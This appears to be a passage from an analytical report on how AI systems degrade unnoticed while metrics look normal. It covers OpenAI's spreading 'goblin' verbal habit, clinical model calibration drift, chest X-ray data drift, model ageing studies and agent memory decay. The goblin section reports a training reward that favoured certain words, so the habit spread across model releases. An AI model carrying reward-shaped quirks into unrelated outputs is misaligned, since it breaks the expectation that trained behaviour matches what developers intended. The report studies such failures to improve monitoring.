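OpenAI's models also developed a habit of mentioning goblins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check for verbal habits. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the frequency did not look especially alarming at the time, and that no evaluation score had fallen sharply.

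With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase in mentions of goblins. OpenAI then found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of these mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a non-Nerdy one. Counting mentions separately for each personality would have made the source much easier to find.

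The reward OpenAI used to train the Nerdy style favoured answers with the words "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit of using these words also spread to answers without that style. OpenAI found many such words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and describes how a retraining loop can strengthen such a habit.

About four months passed between the first measurement in November and the discovery of the likely cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and used the words more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with that personality. This is the clearest case here of a persistent trend in a chatbot that its developer recognised late. Unlike the logarithm in the first section, the habit grew from one model release to the next. The case doesn't show that a single deployed model drifted, or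 that the increase would have continued without limit. The habit was mostly harmless, but a developer could overlook a more serious one for the same reason.

### Clinical models that kept ranking patients well

The most detailed evidence of gradual decline comes from medicine. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. The organisation did not change the models or their decision thresholds in that time.

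A common measure for such models is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't. Kopanitsa also measured calibration, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

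| System | AUROC before deployment, in the first 6 months, and later | Calibration slope in the same periods |
|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

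AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If a fault halved every predicted risk, AUROC would stay the same, but doctors would see fewer patients cross the threshold for action.

The later figures for System A show how large such an error can be. Its slope was 0.71, and its calibration intercept, a second measure of the error, was −0.36. If both come from the same fitted line, about 65% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% moved to intensive care within a day, as did about 8% of those with a predicted risk of 5%. The model still ranked the first group above the second.

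Kopanitsa concludes that calibration changed earlier and more consistently than AUROC. The data support this well for Systems A and B, whose calibration slopes fell by about 3.5 and 2.8 standard errors in the first six months, while AUROC fell by about one or less. The order is less clear for System D, because the slope fell by 1.7 standard errors and AUROC by 2.1. A team monitoring only calibration could have missed the earlier sign in that system.

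Missing input data was another possible warning sign. Of all the indicators Kopanitsa examined, the share of missing inputs was the most strongly associated with worsening calibration in Systems A, B and C. In System D, the strongest association was with changes in which inputs were available. Hospitals can measure both immediately, whereas the outcomes needed to check a prediction took between one day and eight weeks to arrive.

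The evidence about causes is weaker, because each system provides only 18 to 24 monthly readings and several quantities changed over the same period. Kopanitsa therefore presents the results as associations. The study is also a retrospective analysis by one author, so it shows what regular calibration checks could have revealed, not how quickly the hospital staff would have acted on them.

### Chest X-rays during the first COVID-19 wave

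A steady metric can also be accurate when the data have changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested a model for detecting 14 findings in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital system. The model's average AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave of COVID-19, although the pandemic had changed which patients came to hospital and which diseases they had.

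A separate detector did respond, after a delay. It combined image features with the model's predictions, then applied MMD, one of the tests in Singh's comparison. Kore and colleagues used a rolling baseline, with 500 images from each of the two periods, and the detector responded to both the start and the end of the wave. The second response marked another change in the data and could have occurred even if the hospital was returning to normal.

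The detector also needed many images to find some simpler changes. In one experiment, the researchers added male patients to the newer sample to raise the proportion of men. With 4,000 images, the test detected the change when the added patients made up 40% of the sample. With 500 images, it didn't detect the change at any level up to 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 new X-rays.

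The case establishes that the model's surroundings changed suddenly during the wave, but not that the model became worse at its task. Its AUROC may have stayed level because it still recognised the 14 findings. But the researchers obtained their "correct" answers by running software on radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have affected those answers. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later paper on chest X-rays, treats this kind of uncertainty as a general problem. When monitors disagree, someone has to determine what changed and whether it justifies any action.

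Kore and colleagues also explain how an audit can produce a steady number after the population changes. Suppose a hospital checks the same mix of 90 men and 10 women every month. Its model gives false alerts for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an overall rate of 9%. If the patients then become 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the audit still gives 9%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't match its own counts.) The fixed sample still measures the model's performance for each group, but the hospital has to weight those results by each group's share of current patients to get the true overall rate.

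### How models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied four types of model on 32 historical datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data and tested it on later data, repeating this in 20,000 simulated deployments with random start dates and delays. They report that quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset.

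Some models got worse gradually, but on one dataset a neural network worked well for about a year before its error rose sharply. A simpler linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between the best and worst quarters of results changed greatly. An operator who monitored only the median would miss this change, which a chart of the 75th percentile would show.

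The 91% figure is not an estimate of how many deployed AI systems will decline. Of the 32 datasets, 26 came from airports and company shares, and conditions at different airports, or the prices of different shares, are often correlated. The researchers also excluded datasets with abrupt changes to study ageing in steadier data. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figure to medical tools and describes decline as a risk, not as inevitable.

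Newer studies try to separate the age of a model from the difficulty of the period in which it works. *Drift Happens* (2026) calculates a forgetting curve for image classifiers:

F(ℓ) = average over i of M(i, i+ℓ),

where M(i, j) is the accuracy in period j of a model trained on data up to period i. Averaging over many training dates makes the result depend less on any one difficult period. The separation is incomplete, though. With ten periods, there are nine pairs one period apart but only one pair nine periods apart, so the end of the curve depends entirely on how the first model performs in the last period.

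*Temporal Generalization* (2025) more directly compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with another updated every month. The gap between them on the same new data widens over time. An operator could use the same method. If a deployed model stays at 80% accuracy while a newly trained copy improves from 80% to 86%, the flat score hides how far the deployed model has fallen behind what is now possible. This could happen if new data made the task easier for an up-to-date model.

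Choosing the model that declines most slowly can mean choosing one that performs poorly from the start. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares ways of training clinical models for long-term use. In one comparison, a method called Maximin had the slowest long-term decline, losing only 1.77% over eight years, but it also started with the lowest worst-case AUROC, at 0.731.

AI agents can get worse over time even if nobody changes their weights, because the notes they keep between sessions change. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested this on artificial timelines and found that agents could give well-formed replies despite memory errors. A monitor that checks only the format of replies would miss these errors. A better test would be to ask the agent about facts whose current values the operator knows.

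### What the published cases can support

The table compares what each case revealed. The times are approximate and do not all measure the same thing, because some accounts give the date someone noticed a problem and others the date someone found its cause.

| Case | Monitored number and what it showed | What was changing | Revealing signal | Time | Kind of hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
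| Google Flu Trends | Flu estimates with a normal seasonal pattern | Search behaviour | CDC figures | 18 months until widely reported | Settling at the wrong level, probably after sudden changes |
| Claude Code | Internal evaluations, which initially reproduced no fault | Three product changes | User reports and broader tests | 4 to 34 days until each fix | Sudden change |
| GPT-4o | Good offline and A/B test results | A new version of the model | User feedback and internal signals | 2 days after full release | Sudden change |
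| Codex | Main product metrics, with no immediate sign of trouble | Share of sessions with compaction | User reports and targeted tests | About 6 weeks until the published findings | Partly slow drift |
| Goblins | Evaluations, with no obvious drop | A verbal habit | User and staff reports, then word counts | About 4 months from first measurement to likely cause | Slow drift across models |
| Clinical models A and B | Nearly level AUROC in the first 6 months | Accuracy of predicted risks | Calibration slope | Within months, in hindsight | Slow drift |
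| Chest X-rays | Level average AUROC | Patients and diseases | Test on images and predictions | After a delay | Sudden change, with no proven failure |
| Simulated ageing | Low median error in some cases | Spread of errors | 25th and 75th percentiles | Varied | Often slow drift |

These cases show that normal-looking metrics can coexist with each kind of hidden failure. They don't show how often this happens, because people rarely publish cases in which metrics were steady and nothing was wrong. Suppose 1,000 services have steady metrics for a year, and 30 of them hide a failure. If the operators publish 10 of those 30 failures and two of the other 970 cases, 83% of the published cases involve a hidden failure, although the true rate is 3%.

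Selection can also make failures seem rarer than they are, because undiscovered failures don't get published. Slow drift is harder to discover than a sudden change because users can compare a product with how it worked last week but may not remember how it worked a year ago. The number of sudden changes among the published cases is therefore weak evidence about whether sudden changes are more common than slow drift.

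Companies also choose what to explain. Each of the four accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI concerns behaviour that users could see. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its explanation of the goblins a day after outsiders pointed out an instruction telling Codex not to mention them. InfoQ reports that Claude Code users had also complained that the product handed tasks to a smaller model, a complaint Anthropic does not discuss in its account. The companies' accounts are valuable because they draw on records outsiders lack, but outsiders usually can't check whether another cause was left out.

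In medicine, formal reporting of harm doesn't solve this problem. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that such reports are typically infrequent for medical devices. It adds that if radiologists stop reading the X-rays that an AI system calls normal, hospitals can no longer routinely compare the system's readings with the radiologists'. The paper suggests that radiologists could continue to read a random selection of these X-rays.

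Routine monitoring does catch some problems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. For two algorithms, the weekly number of runs fell to zero, and staff noticed from a routine email and charts. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the algorithm. In the other, a change in technical infrastructure had stopped the scans from arriving. An unexpected rise in use of a third algorithm came from a new user who had misunderstood the interface.

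These alarms worked, but they tracked how often the algorithms ran, and a normal number of runs would not show whether the algorithms were right. Cook and colleagues say that few, if any, articles describe practical experience of monitoring radiology algorithms. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* also finds few recent reports on monitoring clinical AI in operation.

To estimate how often steady metrics hide a failure, researchers would need to choose a group of systems before knowing how they perform, check each one with an independent measure, and publish every result. Kopanitsa's study comes closest, but it covers only four systems from one organisation and excludes any that the organisation retrained or adjusted. Calibration worsened in all four, but even if they had been a random sample of clinical AI systems, the true rate could be as low as 47% at the usual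 95% confidence level.
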